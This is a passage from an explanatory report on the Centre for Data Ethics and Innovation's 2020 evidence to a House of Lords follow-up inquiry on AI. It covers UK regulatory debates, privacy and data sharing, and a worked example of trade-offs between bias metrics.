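# The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's evidence to the House of Lords follow-up inquiry on AI, 2020

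## The inquiry, the CDEI and its witness

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a UK government advisory body on the use of data and artificial intelligence (AI). On 14 October 2020 its chair, Roger Taylor, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the UK Parliament. The Liaison Committee was examining what had resulted from another Lords committee's April 2018 report on AI. That report had made recommendations for the government and for several new public bodies, including the CDEI, which was so new that it had no chair until July 2018. The Liaison Committee published its own report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, on 18 December 2020, and the government replied in February 2021.

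### How the Lords came to follow up their own report

The House of Lords reappoints some of its select committees every session and appoints others for a single task. UK Parliament's guide to Lords procedure states that a single-task committee ceases to exist once it has completed its task, usually by reporting to the House. The Lords called these ad hoc committees until 2019–20 and now call them special inquiry committees. Since a review in 2013, the House has appointed four of them each session, according to Randalls Monitoring's *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025). Members propose the subjects, and the Liaison Committee, which oversees the other Lords committees, decides which to put to the House.

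A special inquiry committee spends months learning a subject and makes its recommendations, but it disbands before anyone can tell whether ministers acted on them. Lord McFall of Alcluith, the Senior Deputy Speaker and chair of the Liaison Committee, acknowledged this drawback in the Lords on 3 October 2019, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)* (2019). An 18-month review of the committee system had identified two particular criticisms of special inquiries, one of which was weak follow-up.

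Under the remedy McFall proposed, the chair of the former committee asks the Liaison Committee to reopen the subject. If the Liaison Committee agrees, it co-opts that chair and three former members, holds a small number of evidence sessions and publishes a short report. The government must then respond to it as it would to any other report. The House accepted this proposal and all the review's other recommendations, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of House of Lords investigative and scrutiny committee activity in 2019–20* (2020).

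AI was the first subject to go through the new procedure, according to UK Parliament's *AI in the UK* (2020), the notice announcing the hearing. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the AI committee, returned with four of its former members, one more than McFall had described. The people who had written the 2018 recommendations were therefore responsible for asking about them. They knew the detail better than other members of the House, but they also had a stake in the answers.

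### What the 2018 report asked of the CDEI

When the AI committee was finishing its work, the CDEI was still mostly a plan. The government had announced it in the Industrial Strategy in November 2017 and advertised for a chair of an interim version in January 2018. Matt Hancock, then the responsible minister, told the committee that the new centre would not be a regulator but would provide leadership on how AI was used. He still gave it a long list of jobs: an ethical framework, standards for the use of data, changes to policy, public advocacy for the technology, and "data trusts", meaning agreed arrangements through which organisations could share data safely.

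The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee's *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018) called this remit extensive and potentially challenging for any organisation, let alone a new one. Hancock had cited the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which a 1990 Act set up to oversee fertility treatment, as a model, and the government planned to give the CDEI a statutory basis too. The committee thought this looked rather like a regulator. It warned the government against creating one inadvertently, but said the plans could serve as a blueprint if the country ever needed one.

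The committee's most concrete request was for the CDEI to draw up an "AI code", a code of ethical conduct for organisations in every sector, with the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute, the national research centre for AI. According to UK Parliament's news item on the report, other countries could adopt the code too. The committee wanted it because companies were already writing their own principles (IBM had three and the accounting software firm Sage had five). Witnesses complained that nobody was co-ordinating these efforts nationally, and it was far from clear that the principles changed what engineers did. The committee feared "a meaningless box-ticking exercise", and when it asked Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia how the firm made sure its staff complied with its principles, he struggled to answer.

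The committee also wanted the CDEI's help with regulation. Witnesses had disagreed about whether AI needed new law, and the committee opposed a general AI law for the time being. It thought sector regulators, each responsible for one industry, were best placed to judge what their industries needed. Some harms might not be covered by any existing regulator, so the committee asked the Office for AI, a government policy unit, to work with the CDEI to identify the gaps, "if any", in existing regulation.

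These recommendations reflected a worry that there were too many bodies. One witness, Nicola Perrin, had complained of a "proliferation of different bodies" even before the government announced the CDEI, the AI Council and the Office for AI. The committee wanted the Office for AI to co-ordinate the new bodies, and all of them to agree their work programmes with one another every quarter.

### The CDEI in October 2020

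The government settled the CDEI's design in November 2018, after a 12-week consultation that drew more than 100 responses, including ones from the data protection regulator and the Lords AI committee. According to the government's published reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), ministers thought existing law was an adequate foundation for governing data and AI, but they created the body because they wanted a permanent way to identify where clearer guidance or new regulation was needed.

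The terms of reference gave the CDEI three functions:

1. To analyse and anticipate risks and opportunities, which included reviewing existing regulation for gaps and studying public attitudes.
2. To "agree and articulate best practice" in the responsible use of data and AI.
3. To advise the government on what action to take, and to give regulators expert support.

The first of these matches the AI committee's request on regulatory gaps quite closely, but the fit with the AI code is looser. The terms of reference say, under best practice, that the CDEI's work "might include" co-ordinating standards and codes of conduct with industry bodies, public services and consumers. They do not mention an AI code, so the CDEI was free to write one but was not instructed to.

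The CDEI also wasn't free to choose its own priorities. It was an advisory committee of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), staffed by the department's civil servants. The chair answered to the Secretary of State and had to agree each year's work programme with the minister. The government had already commissioned the CDEI's first two studies, on the use of data to shape what people see online and on bias in decisions made with algorithms.

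As safeguards, the terms of reference called for independent and impartial advice, the CDEI's reports were to be public, and the government promised to answer substantive recommendations within six months. But the CDEI had no power to demand information from a company, inspect an AI system or punish anyone. Some respondents to the consultation had suggested a power to request information, but the government put off the question of powers until an Act of Parliament gave the CDEI a statutory basis and set out its functions.

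In 2018 ministers promised an Act to make the CDEI a permanent statutory body "at the earliest appropriate opportunity". They described the existing CDEI as an interim body that would let them test the value of its functions before creating a permanent one. When Taylor appeared before the Lords almost two years later, Parliament had not passed the Act, and ministers could still reshape or close the CDEI without asking Parliament. Any influence it had depended on the quality of its advice and others' willingness to listen.

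Respondents to the consultation had also disagreed about what the CDEI was for. Some businesses thought the plan focused too much on ethics and neglected innovation. Charities and academics thought the two aims might conflict, and some feared that a body with close links to industry could not effectively challenge unethical practice. The government replied that ethics and innovation supported each other and that the CDEI should promote both.

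The CDEI's *AI Barometer*, published in June 2020, was available to the Lords by the time of the hearing. It surveyed the use of AI and data in five sectors and the barriers to using them responsibly.

### The other bodies

A reader needs to know about six more organisations to follow the evidence. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the only regulator among them.

- The ICO enforced data protection law, which applies to AI whenever a system processes personal data.
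- The Office for AI was a joint unit of DCMS and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), and it co-ordinated the government's AI policy.
- The AI Council was a committee of independent experts from industry, academia and the public sector that advised the government. Tabitha Goldstaub chaired it, according to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On*.
- The Regulatory Horizons Council looked across all industries, from genetic engineering to self-driving cars, and considered whether new technology called for changes in regulation.
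- The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum was a new arrangement through which the ICO worked with the Competition and Markets Authority and with Ofcom, the communications regulator, on matters where their duties overlapped.
- The Ada Lovelace Institute stood outside government, as an independent research institute with a mission to make data and AI work for people and society.

The two newest bodies, the Regulatory Horizons Council and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, did not exist when the AI committee reported in 2018. They added to the crowding that had already worried the committee.

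### Three sessions in one morning

The Liaison Committee took all its oral evidence for the inquiry on 14 October 2020. It heard three panels by video because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Start | Witnesses | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 9.30 am | Professor Dame Wendy Hall (University of Southampton), Professor Michael Wooldridge (University of Oxford and Alan Turing Institute), Dr Daniel Susskind (Balliol College, Oxford) | 1–6 |
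| 10.15 am | Simon McDougall (ICO), Carly Kind (Ada Lovelace Institute), Roger Taylor (CDEI) | 7–13 |
| 11.00 am | Caroline Dinenage MP (minister at DCMS), Amanda Solloway MP (minister at BEIS), Lorna Gratton | from 14 |

The panels were connected in ways the table doesn't show. Hall, an academic witness in the first session, chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose director spoke in the second. She was also the AI Council's "skills champion".

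Taylor shared a slot of about 45 minutes with two other witnesses. In the transcript, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Question 7 is only McFall's welcome. Clement-Jones and the four other former members of the AI committee asked all the other questions, and Taylor spoke seven times. Parliament had published the likely questions two days earlier, covering the ethical development of AI, the fitness of regulation, the balance between privacy and the public good, and co-operation between public bodies. The members kept close to that list and added a question about the Industrial Strategy, but none of them asked Taylor what had happened to the AI code.

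The inquiry's entry in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* listing includes oral transcripts, letters, declarations of interest, a report and a government response, but no written evidence from anyone. The CDEI's evidence to the inquiry therefore consists of what Taylor said in that one session. Taylor's remarks are best read with this in mind, because an answer of a few paragraphs, given without notice of any follow-up question, cannot carry as much weight as a considered institutional submission.

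### Questioner and witness

One of Taylor's questioners, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, was also a colleague. Croft had been a member of the AI committee in 2017–18 and then a founding member of the CDEI's board. Croft had therefore helped to write the recommendations to the CDEI and to govern the body that received them, and now sat with the committee that was checking on the result. According to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's transcript, Croft declared the board seat and some work with the Ada Lovelace Institute in the 9.30 session. This met the need for openness but did not make Croft a detached judge of the CDEI. In the second session Croft did not repeat the declaration but mentioned having worked closely with Taylor and Kind. Croft then asked about privacy, the public good and the government's proposed national data strategy, but not about the CDEI's own performance.

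Taylor, too, held a second post in 2020, as chair of Ofqual, the regulator of school examinations in England. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. Schools received the A-level results, on which most university places depend, on 13 August. After days of protest from pupils whose grades the model had lowered, Ofqual abandoned it on 17 August and let the teachers' grades stand. This was the most prominent British dispute that year over a public body's use of an algorithm, and it ended less than two months before the hearing.

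The A-level results came up once, when Kind cited them as a case in which people had defined fairness in different ways. Taylor spoke next, about the difficulty of choosing between measures of bias, and did not mention the exams. No member asked about them. Taylor was there to speak for the CDEI, and a simple statistical model for grading is not what most people mean by AI, so the members had some excuse for not asking about Ofqual. Still, they were asking how public bodies could use algorithms in ways that people would accept, and Taylor had just chaired a body that had failed to do so.

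## What the CDEI told the committee, and where other witnesses differed

Lord Clement-Jones began the second session by asking how best to ensure that government, industry and academia developed and used AI ethically. Taylor replied by describing the CDEI's work (House of Lords Liaison Committee transcript, Question 8). The CDEI monitored how organisations used AI, looking for what held them back and for gaps in regulation that allowed misuse. It tried to learn which uses of AI the public would accept, especially uses by government. It helped organisations apply existing law to new technology. It also wanted organisations with skilled and diverse staff to have access to good data without endangering privacy.

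The strongest form of Taylor's argument was that uncertainty does more damage than a shortage of rules. An organisation that cannot tell whether its algorithm is acceptable may go ahead and harm people, or it may abandon something useful. Another law would not help much if nobody knew how to apply it either. Clear methods and a better sense of what people will accept would help straight away, and an advisory body can supply both without legal powers.

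### The research behind Taylor's answers

Much of this diagnosis came from the AI Barometer. To produce it, the CDEI (2020) listed the opportunities and risks that AI might bring over three years in criminal justice, financial services, health and social care, digital and social media, and energy and utilities. More than 100 people from industry, universities, government and civil society took part. In a survey, panellists compared two risks at a time and picked the one that seemed more likely or more serious. The CDEI used these choices to rank the risks, then used the results to start discussion in workshops.

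Panellists ranked biased algorithms as a high risk in almost every sector. They also worried about systems that nobody could explain, regulators with too few resources, and consent procedures that let companies collect data without people's real agreement. They thought AI could improve back-office work fairly easily. The largest benefits, such as a fairer justice system or better tracking of disease, would be harder to achieve because they required sensitive personal data and co-operation between many organisations. Taylor wrote in the foreword that these benefits were unlikely without "concerted government support and a clear national policy".

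The rankings record expert opinion, so they are more useful for deciding where to look for harm than for measuring it. In evidence, Taylor did not mention the panels' finding that some companies have a financial reason not to act. A social media firm, for example, may lose revenue if it tackles disinformation. The organisations in Taylor's examples wanted to behave well but lacked guidance.

Taylor's example of public engagement was the CDEI's work on microtargeting, the use of personal data to choose what each person sees online. The CDEI gathered groups of people, explained the practice and asked what they found acceptable. According to the CDEI's *Online targeting* (2020), people liked the convenience and did not want targeting to stop, but when they learned how common and sophisticated it was, they worried about vulnerable users and wanted more control. This method suits a subject that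 few people have thought about, although the answers may depend on how the organisers explain it.

The CDEI had less to tell the committee about bias. Its two-year strategy had promised a final report by March 2020 (CDEI, 2019), but the CDEI later said that Covid-19 had delayed it. The CDEI (2020) published the report, which covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, on 27 November, six weeks after the hearing. Taylor could therefore only outline the problem, telling the Lords that there are many definitions of bias and that an organisation "will definitely find" that its algorithm fails one of them.

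For example, suppose a lender assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 200 in group A and 100 in group B would fail to repay a loan. The lender's algorithm is equally accurate for both groups, flagging 80% of those who would not repay and wrongly flagging 10% of those who would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would not repay, and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 80 | 90 |
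| Share of flagged people who would not repay | 67% | 47% |

The error rates are the same for both groups, but a flag is much less reliable for someone in group B. If the lender adjusts the algorithm to make flags equally reliable, the error rates will differ. When the groups' repayment rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, no adjustment can equalise all of these measures. The lender has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more, and Taylor wanted organisations to make such decisions openly and be able to defend them.

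In answer to Question 11, Taylor said the CDEI was "trying to bring a consistent methodology" to judgements of this sort. The questions were whether a use of data was in the public interest, whether it did what the organisation had said it would, and whether the public accepted it. Taylor mentioned work with Bristol, where, according to the CDEI's *Testing new approaches to responsible innovation* (2020), the city council was trying out a "trust matrix" from the CDEI's research on data sharing. The CDEI was also helping Police Scotland and the Ministry of Defence to write their own frameworks, and it planned to compare the projects and consider whether other organisations could use the same approaches. A consistent methodology was still an aim in late 2020, and it depended on organisations choosing to adopt it, because the CDEI did not tell its partners what to do.

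### Whether existing regulation was enough

Baroness Rock, who like Croft sat on the CDEI's board, asked in Question 9 whether regulation was fit for the pace of AI. Taylor thought the country had strong regulators and a good legal framework, but that social media clearly needed new rules. In its review of online targeting, the CDEI had examined eight regulators and concluded that the public could not rely on existing law or self-regulation to hold platforms to account. It wanted the government's planned online harms regulator to have a code of practice, and powers to demand information from platforms and to make them open their data to independent experts. It proposed no specific restrictions on targeting.

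Elsewhere, Taylor said, the more significant gap was in knowing how existing laws and ethical standards applied to data-driven systems. The CDEI was working on AI assurance, the use of audit, testing and monitoring to check how a system behaves. Taylor warned against treating a system that had passed a test as "good to go". This makes sense because a test covers only one moment and the cases the testers thought of. The system may later deal with different people or conditions, and some systems keep learning after launch. Taylor therefore wanted careful monitoring, and boards with the skills to understand how their algorithms were behaving.

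Taylor credited this warning to "Daniel", meaning Susskind, but it was closer to what Wooldridge had said. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's transcript of the first session (Questions 2 and 3), Wooldridge warned that people come to rely on a system because it seems to make the right decisions. One example was a system used in Durham to help judge whether to hold people in police cells overnight. Taylor extended the concern from users who trusted a machine too readily to organisations that trusted an audit.

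Under Question 12, Taylor added that most governance takes place inside organisations, not in their dealings with regulators. Taylor said regulators also needed to improve their skills, and that while the ICO and the Financial Conduct Authority were moving quickly, others had much more to do. One reason, the CDEI had heard from its Barometer panels, was that regulators struggled to hire data scientists because they were competing with private firms in the sectors they oversaw.

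Simon McDougall, the deputy information commissioner, was more satisfied with the position. When Clement-Jones asked whether the ICO needed a broader remit that explicitly covered AI, McDougall replied that it would be hard to define one. He said most of the difficult cases involved personal data, so data protection law already applied. That law required organisations to be transparent and accountable, and included rules on automated decisions. The ICO had also published guidance on auditing AI systems and, with the Alan Turing Institute, on explaining AI decisions.

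McDougall compared AI with cybersecurity, where most of the breaches the ICO dealt with came from basic errors such as failing to update servers. The worst AI failures might also come from missed basic steps. This supports Taylor's emphasis on applying existing rules, and McDougall agreed that checks had to continue after launch. But McDougall was a regulator judging how far the ICO's own law reached, and data protection law does not cover AI that uses no personal data. The Barometer included such uses, including systems that predict when parts of an energy network will need maintenance.

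Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, disagreed more sharply. Under Question 8, Kind said that self-regulation and internal ethics processes had not secured accountability or public trust. Members of the public repeatedly told the institute's researchers that their trust depended on outside oversight. Hall, who chaired the institute, had told the Lords less than an hour earlier that "we have to self-regulate", but also wanted companies to audit their algorithms and data for bias.

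Kind did not want to rush into legislation, but thought the law was clearly inadequate in some areas, such as facial recognition, where the Court of Appeal had recently found the legal framework insufficient. Under Question 9, Kind suggested that researchers should be free to develop AI, but that it should go through some form of quality assurance or approval before anyone used it on the public. Kind said companies were "beta testing" their products on people, and that without a stamp of approval the public might never trust self-driving cars or AI in healthcare. Kind did not say who would approve systems or what requirements they would have to meet.

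West Midlands Police already had an ethics committee that included lay members. Kind praised it, as did the CDEI in the Barometer. The force had promised not to proceed with technology projects without the committee's approval. The CDEI noted doubts about whether such a committee could work on a larger scale.

Kind proposed an approval step after Taylor had answered Rock's question, and no member asked for a response to the proposal. The warning about passed tests is a reason to keep checking a system after approval, which is compatible with requiring approval first. The disagreement was over how far to trust organisations to govern themselves. Taylor was right that outsiders see only a fraction of the decisions inside a company, but this does not show that companies make those decisions well. The CDEI's own review had reached a conclusion about social media much like Kind's.

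The ministers' views were closer to McDougall's. At the House of Lords Liaison Committee's third session, Lord Hollick asked whether a framework for ethical AI should have statutory force (Question 17 in the transcript). Caroline Dinenage, the DCMS minister, said that legal instruments were "sufficient for now" and cited data protection law and the public sector's duties under the Equality Act. Clement-Jones then asked whether the Barometer or other work had pointed to any early candidates for regulation. Lorna Gratton, DCMS's director of digital and technology policy and co-head of the Office for AI, had no specific thoughts and said that sectors were best placed to identify the regulation they needed. The Barometer's panels had complained that it was often unclear who was responsible for regulating AI, especially in sectors with several regulators, such as healthcare. Gratton's answer did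 not resolve that problem, though she pointed to growing co-operation between regulators.

### Privacy and the public good

Croft asked in Question 10 whether the UK had the right balance between individual privacy and the public good. Kind rejected the choice as a "false dichotomy". Kind said people had been happy for public bodies to use their data against Covid-19 but also wanted their rights guaranteed. Participants at a round table the institute held with the Royal Society had blamed poor data sharing on missing data, incompatible systems, cultural gaps and a lack of political will, but not generally on privacy law.

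The Ada Lovelace Institute's research in this area included *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020), an online deliberation with 28 members of the public about Covid-19 technologies. A group that size can show how people reason when they have time to think, but not how common a view is.

Kind thought the important conflict set private gain against both privacy and the public good. A few companies, mostly American, held most of the data about people's behaviour, and researchers who wanted to study misinformation about Covid-19 could not access it. Kind wanted regulation to break up this control and criticised the government's proposed national data strategy for treating innovation as a matter of reducing regulatory burdens.

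Taylor agreed with much of this but thought that public bodies were failing to use data as well as they could, partly because of privacy. Privacy-protecting technologies and data trusts could greatly reduce the trade-off between privacy and the use of data, he said, but the country did not use them nearly enough, and nothing could eliminate the trade-off entirely. If officials claimed otherwise, privacy campaigners would rightly correct them, which would damage already fragile public trust. Developers would then become cautious, fearing that the public would not see their work as legitimate.

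Differential privacy, a technique that the CDEI was considering, illustrates Taylor's point. It adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. A parameter, usually written ε, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, so halving ε doubles the average error. The same error may not matter in a count of millions but can make a count of 20 useless.

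Taylor also said that organisations had to work through a complicated mix of data protection law, common law, confidentiality duties and special codes. The CDEI's *Addressing trust in public sector data use* (2020) had found that public bodies sometimes worked out the legal position from scratch for each project, and that negotiations over sharing could delay projects that needed the data. A department might also have to pay for sharing that benefited only another department. The CDEI called the result "tenuous trust": public bodies shared a lot of data, but few people knew about it, and officials tended to communicate in ways that limited negative reactions.

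Taylor told the committee that people cared more about public benefit than about privacy protection. But the CDEI's report cites surveys in which 40–60% of people believed that the government's use of data did not serve their interests, so people may want the benefits and still doubt that they will get them.

Taylor had the better argument on the narrow question, because Kind's evidence was about what people want, and people can want two things that partly conflict. But Taylor did not answer Kind's point about who gains from data, and kept mainly to the use of data for the public good. Computer Weekly's *Public data should not be held by US tech giants* reported Kind's arguments about the false dichotomy and the power of the platforms, but did not mention Taylor.

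### How well government worked together

Lord St John of Bletso suggested in Question 11 that the public saw no unified approach to governing AI across government. Taylor thought that co-ordination between the ICO, the CDEI, the Office for AI, the AI Council and the Regulatory Horizons Council was going well. He said that they talked regularly and that it would become clear over time what the "long-term institutional landscape" should look like. McDougall's verdict was "so far, so good". Both men helped to run the arrangements they were describing, and they had held only initial talks with the Regulatory Horizons Council.

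Clement-Jones then asked where that council fitted in. Taylor acknowledged a "very clear overlap" with the CDEI on the regulation of AI. Unlike the council, the CDEI dealt only with AI, but it also looked at audit, governance inside organisations and what the public would accept. The two bodies were co-ordinating to avoid duplicating or contradicting each other. When Clement-Jones suggested that the CDEI was not policing the boundary, Taylor replied that the two bodies were working together. Taylor mentioned no formal agreement about which would lead.

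Taylor was less positive about how public bodies used AI, saying that local organisations did not work to uniform standards and that there was "significant variation in practice". Kind said this was because central government published principles, but councils did not have the resources or support to apply them. In the third session, under Question 18, Gratton called this "slightly disappointing" and said that councils could buy systems through the government's new AI marketplace. She promised to make sure guidance reached them. Better circulation would help councils that had not seen the guidance, but Kind had said that councils also lacked the capacity to follow it.

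The ministers defended the spread of responsibilities. Amanda Solloway, the BEIS minister, had asked for a grid of who did what because she "was not quite sure where everything sat". Dinenage admitted that the grid looked complicated but saw the arrangement as a strength. She argued that if one minister took charge of AI, other departments might disengage (Question 19). As a health minister, she had inherited a strategy for carers that ignored schools and welfare, and she had brought in other departments until seven ministers signed it. Her example is a good argument for involving other departments, but it also shows that someone had to lead the work.

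In Question 13, Hollick asked how far the government had achieved its aims for AI in the Industrial Strategy. Taylor saw good progress but thought the country was still "in the foothills". Taylor also saw "a real benefit" in greater co-ordination through national leadership and clear objectives. Ministers could set goals for a sector, such as education, or for matters affecting every sector, such as digital identity and data trusts. Taylor was calling for central direction, which a single minister for AI might or might not provide.

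Kind was more critical, saying that the government had talked much more about leading the world in ethical AI a year earlier, and that the ambition no longer seemed to be near the top of its agenda. Kind contrasted this with Canada, which required public bodies to assess an algorithm's impact before they bought or deployed it. In response to Question 20, Dinenage still spoke of the UK's reputation as a "safe, ethical, humane" place to do business, but most of the ministers' answers concerned investment, start-ups and talent.

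### What Taylor did not ask for

Taylor did not ask the committee for anything on the CDEI's behalf, whether new powers, a statutory footing or the job of setting national standards.

These questions were unresolved in October 2020. The CDEI's terms of reference, reprinted in its strategy, required it to assess whether it would need specific powers once it had a statutory basis. *Lord Evans to Minister for AI* restated a 2020 recommendation by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office. That committee supported a role for the CDEI in finding regulatory gaps and advising regulators, but wanted the government to clarify the CDEI's purpose first. On 9 September, Clement-Jones had asked in the Lords whether it was now crucial to put the CDEI on a statutory footing. The minister, Baroness Barran, referred to the National Data Strategy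 but did not answer the question (Parallel Parliament, 2020).

No member asked Taylor the question five weeks later. Taylor may also have had a reason not to volunteer an answer, because DCMS was consulting on the CDEI's future and Taylor, as chair, answered to its Secretary of State. The UK government's *UK National Data Strategy consultation* asked how statutory status would help the CDEI do its job. It also asked whether people agreed with three functions for the CDEI: monitoring AI, working with partners, and piloting and testing possible interventions. The list did not include co-ordinating standards and codes of conduct, which the terms of reference had allowed since 2018.

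## How the committee used the evidence

The former AI committee members who questioned Taylor also drafted the 2020 report. McFall said at the end of the hearing that they would write it and send it to the House of Lords Liaison Committee for agreement, according to that committee's transcript of the third session. Two of the five drafters, Croft and Rock, sat on the CDEI's board.

Besides Taylor's evidence, the drafters had oral evidence from eight other witnesses, a science minister's written reply to the committee's questions, and their own conclusions from 2018. A recommendation that matches what Taylor said may therefore have come entirely from other sources.

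The committee clearly used some of the evidence. It quoted Taylor on the difficulty of making sense of existing laws and ethical standards, according to *UK House of Lords AI Report*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman that misnames him "Simon Taylor". A 2021 article by another law firm, CMS, describes the committee's reasoning on regulation using several phrases from the hearing. McDougall had called the existing framework "broadly applicable" to AI, Kind had seen no need to "rush" into legislation, Gratton had thought each sector "best placed" to identify the regulation it needed, and Taylor had said that regulators needed to "upskill".

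The table sets Taylor's evidence beside the committee's numbered conclusions, which are reprinted in DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

| Paragraphs | Taylor's evidence | The committee's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19–21 | Public bodies explain their use of data badly and make too little use of data trusts | Ministers should explain how data is used, and work on data trusts should speed up |
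| 33 | No mention of a role abroad | The CDEI should lead discussion at home and abroad, and challenge unethical uses of AI |
| 34 | The CDEI is developing a consistent method, and no single test is enough | The CDEI should publish national standards in two frameworks |
| 60 | The main gap is in knowing how to apply existing law | No cross-cutting regulation for now, with sector regulators taking the lead |
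| 61 | Some regulators need better skills | The ICO should run a training course by July 2021 |
| 71–73 | The public bodies co-ordinate well, but national leadership would help | A Cabinet committee should set direction and commission a five-year strategy |

### Regulation and data

In paragraph 60 the committee concluded that the challenges of AI "cannot currently be tackled by cross-cutting regulation", meaning rules that apply across all industries. It preferred to rely on sector regulators. The CDEI, the Office for AI and the ICO would help these regulators understand risk and would train their staff.

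Most of this agrees with Taylor, who thought the legal framework was good and that organisations mainly needed help to apply it. It also gave the CDEI work that an adviser could do without legal powers. According to CMS, the committee suggested that policymakers could use the AI Barometer to understand the risks and any need for regulation. Clement-Jones had already raised the Barometer with both Taylor and Gratton. The suggestion does not appear among the conclusions that ministers reprinted and answered.

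The committee moved away from the CDEI's view, and from its own earlier one, on who should look for gaps in regulation. In 2018 the Lords had wanted the Office for AI and the CDEI to do this, and Taylor described it as part of the CDEI's job. In paragraph 60 the committee decided that sector regulators were better placed to find the gaps, which was Gratton's position. A financial regulator knows more about lending than the CDEI did, but a regulator with one industry to watch has little reason to look for gaps that lie between two regulators' responsibilities or outside all of them. Kind had told the Lords that the ICO dealt with some of the risks of AI on social media and the Competition and Markets Authority with others, and had asked whether the country needed a framework for looking at online platforms as a whole.

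CMS also criticised paragraph 60 because it was unclear to the firm on what basis the committee had ruled out cross-cutting rules. The report does not separately discuss the challenges that such rules supposedly could not meet. CMS noted that the committee had referred only briefly to the European Commission's February 2020 white paper, which proposed regulating AI according to risk. The committee did not mention that the European Parliament had adopted proposals for AI regulation in October. European legislators were already working on general rules, so the committee needed to explain why the UK could not do the same.

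The testimony offers reasons to wait, but it does not support the word "cannot". McDougall thought a wider remit for the ICO would be hard to define, and Dinenage thought existing law was enough for now. Kind did not want to hurry either, but the approval step Kind proposed would have applied to cars, policing and medicine. According to CMS, the committee accepted that regulation could help build public trust, but its numbered conclusions contain no approval step. McDougall and Dinenage also relied on data protection and equality law, which already apply across industries. Their evidence shows that general laws can deal with some of AI's problems, but it does not settle whether the country needed another such law.

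Lord Evans, chair of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, made a better argument outside the hearing. In February 2020 his committee had advised against creating a new AI regulator, and he explained why when the Lords debated the 2020 report on 25 May 2022 (Parallel Parliament, 2022). He expected AI to become part of every area of the economy, so regulators would need to consider it as part of the normal working of each industry. This argument favours sector regulators even if a general law is possible.

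The drafters had opposed a general AI law in 2018, and that earlier position probably explains paragraph 60 better than any of the testimony does. A&O Shearman described the 2020 report as an endorsement of that position. The word "currently" left the drafters room to change their minds, and Clement-Jones later did. In the 2022 debate he called for some common requirements across government, business and society, particularly on accountability and transparency. By 2026 he considered voluntary codes and sector-by-sector approaches insufficient, according to Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call for cross-industry AI legislation*.

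In paragraph 61, the committee gave the ICO about seven months to prepare and introduce a training course for other regulators. The CDEI, the Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute would contribute, and the Office for AI would monitor how many regulators used the course. Taylor had wanted regulators to improve their skills, but neither he nor McDougall had proposed a course, and no member had asked McDougall whether the ICO could run one. A basic course might help regulators spot the simple mistakes that McDougall expected to cause some of the worst failures, but it would do less to relieve the shortage of data scientists that the Barometer's panels had described.

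The committee also held similar views to Taylor on public trust in the use of data, and both wanted clearer explanations of how public bodies used it. In paragraphs 19 and 20, the committee called on ministers to actively explain the use of data, and added that the public understood the subject better than the government thought. It wanted faster progress on data trusts, which Taylor had said the country used too little.

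The committee gave the work on data trusts to the AI Council and the Office for AI, although the CDEI had just published its own research on data sharing. The committee's conclusions also leave out Taylor's warning that some trade-off between privacy and the use of data would always remain. A&O Shearman pointed out that the committee did not address how the government should set up data trusts or what form they should take. Those details determine how much control people have over data about them and how much others can use it.

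### From a method to national standards

The committee went well beyond Taylor's evidence on ethics. In paragraph 32 it concluded that people now broadly agreed on ethical AI, and that the task was to build ethics into the development and use of AI systems. The second panel had largely made the same point. Kind told the Lords that organisations had published 100 ethics codes and guidelines since the AI committee began work in 2017, and McDougall also wanted to move from theory to practice.

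Kind, however, had argued that principles such as fairness have no single meaning and change with their cultural setting. Kind therefore thought it more useful to examine particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition, than to discuss ethics in the abstract. This supports practical guidance, but the variation in meaning makes a general national standard harder to write.

In paragraph 34, the committee told the CDEI to publish national standards, although nobody on the second panel had suggested this. The standards would consist of two frameworks, one for the ethical development of AI, including prejudice and bias, and the other for its use by policymakers and businesses. The recommendation looks like a new version of the AI code, which the Lords had requested in 2018 "with a degree of urgency" and which the CDEI had not produced. This time the committee named only the CDEI, and not the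 AI Council or the Alan Turing Institute.

The government already had guidance on AI ethics for the public sector, but the committee judged in paragraph 28 that it was "not a foundation for a countrywide ethical framework". Lord McNally quoted this passage in the 2022 debate, as recorded by Parallel Parliament. The committee wanted standards that developers could apply, the public could understand and other countries could copy. According to A&O Shearman, these standards were to apply to developers generally, though some sectors might need specific exceptions.

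Taylor's evidence about uneven local practice and the harm done by uncertainty supports the case for common standards quite well. With a published standard, a firm would know what others expected of it before it spent money on a system. A council usually cannot examine how a company built its product, but it could require its suppliers to meet the development framework. Consumers could cite the standard when they complained.

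But Taylor had offered a method, a set of questions for an organisation to answer, such as whether a use of data is in the public interest. A standard must also specify which answers are good enough, which is particularly difficult for bias.

In the earlier lender example, the algorithm has equal error rates for two groups, but its flags are less reliable for group B. It would meet a standard based on error rates and fail one based on reliability. The lender could make the flags equally reliable by reducing the number of people it wrongly flags in group B from 90 to 40, while still identifying the same 80 who would not repay. Flags would then be right 67% of the time in both groups. But the lender would wrongly flag 4.4% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 10% in group A, so it would fail the standard based on error rates.

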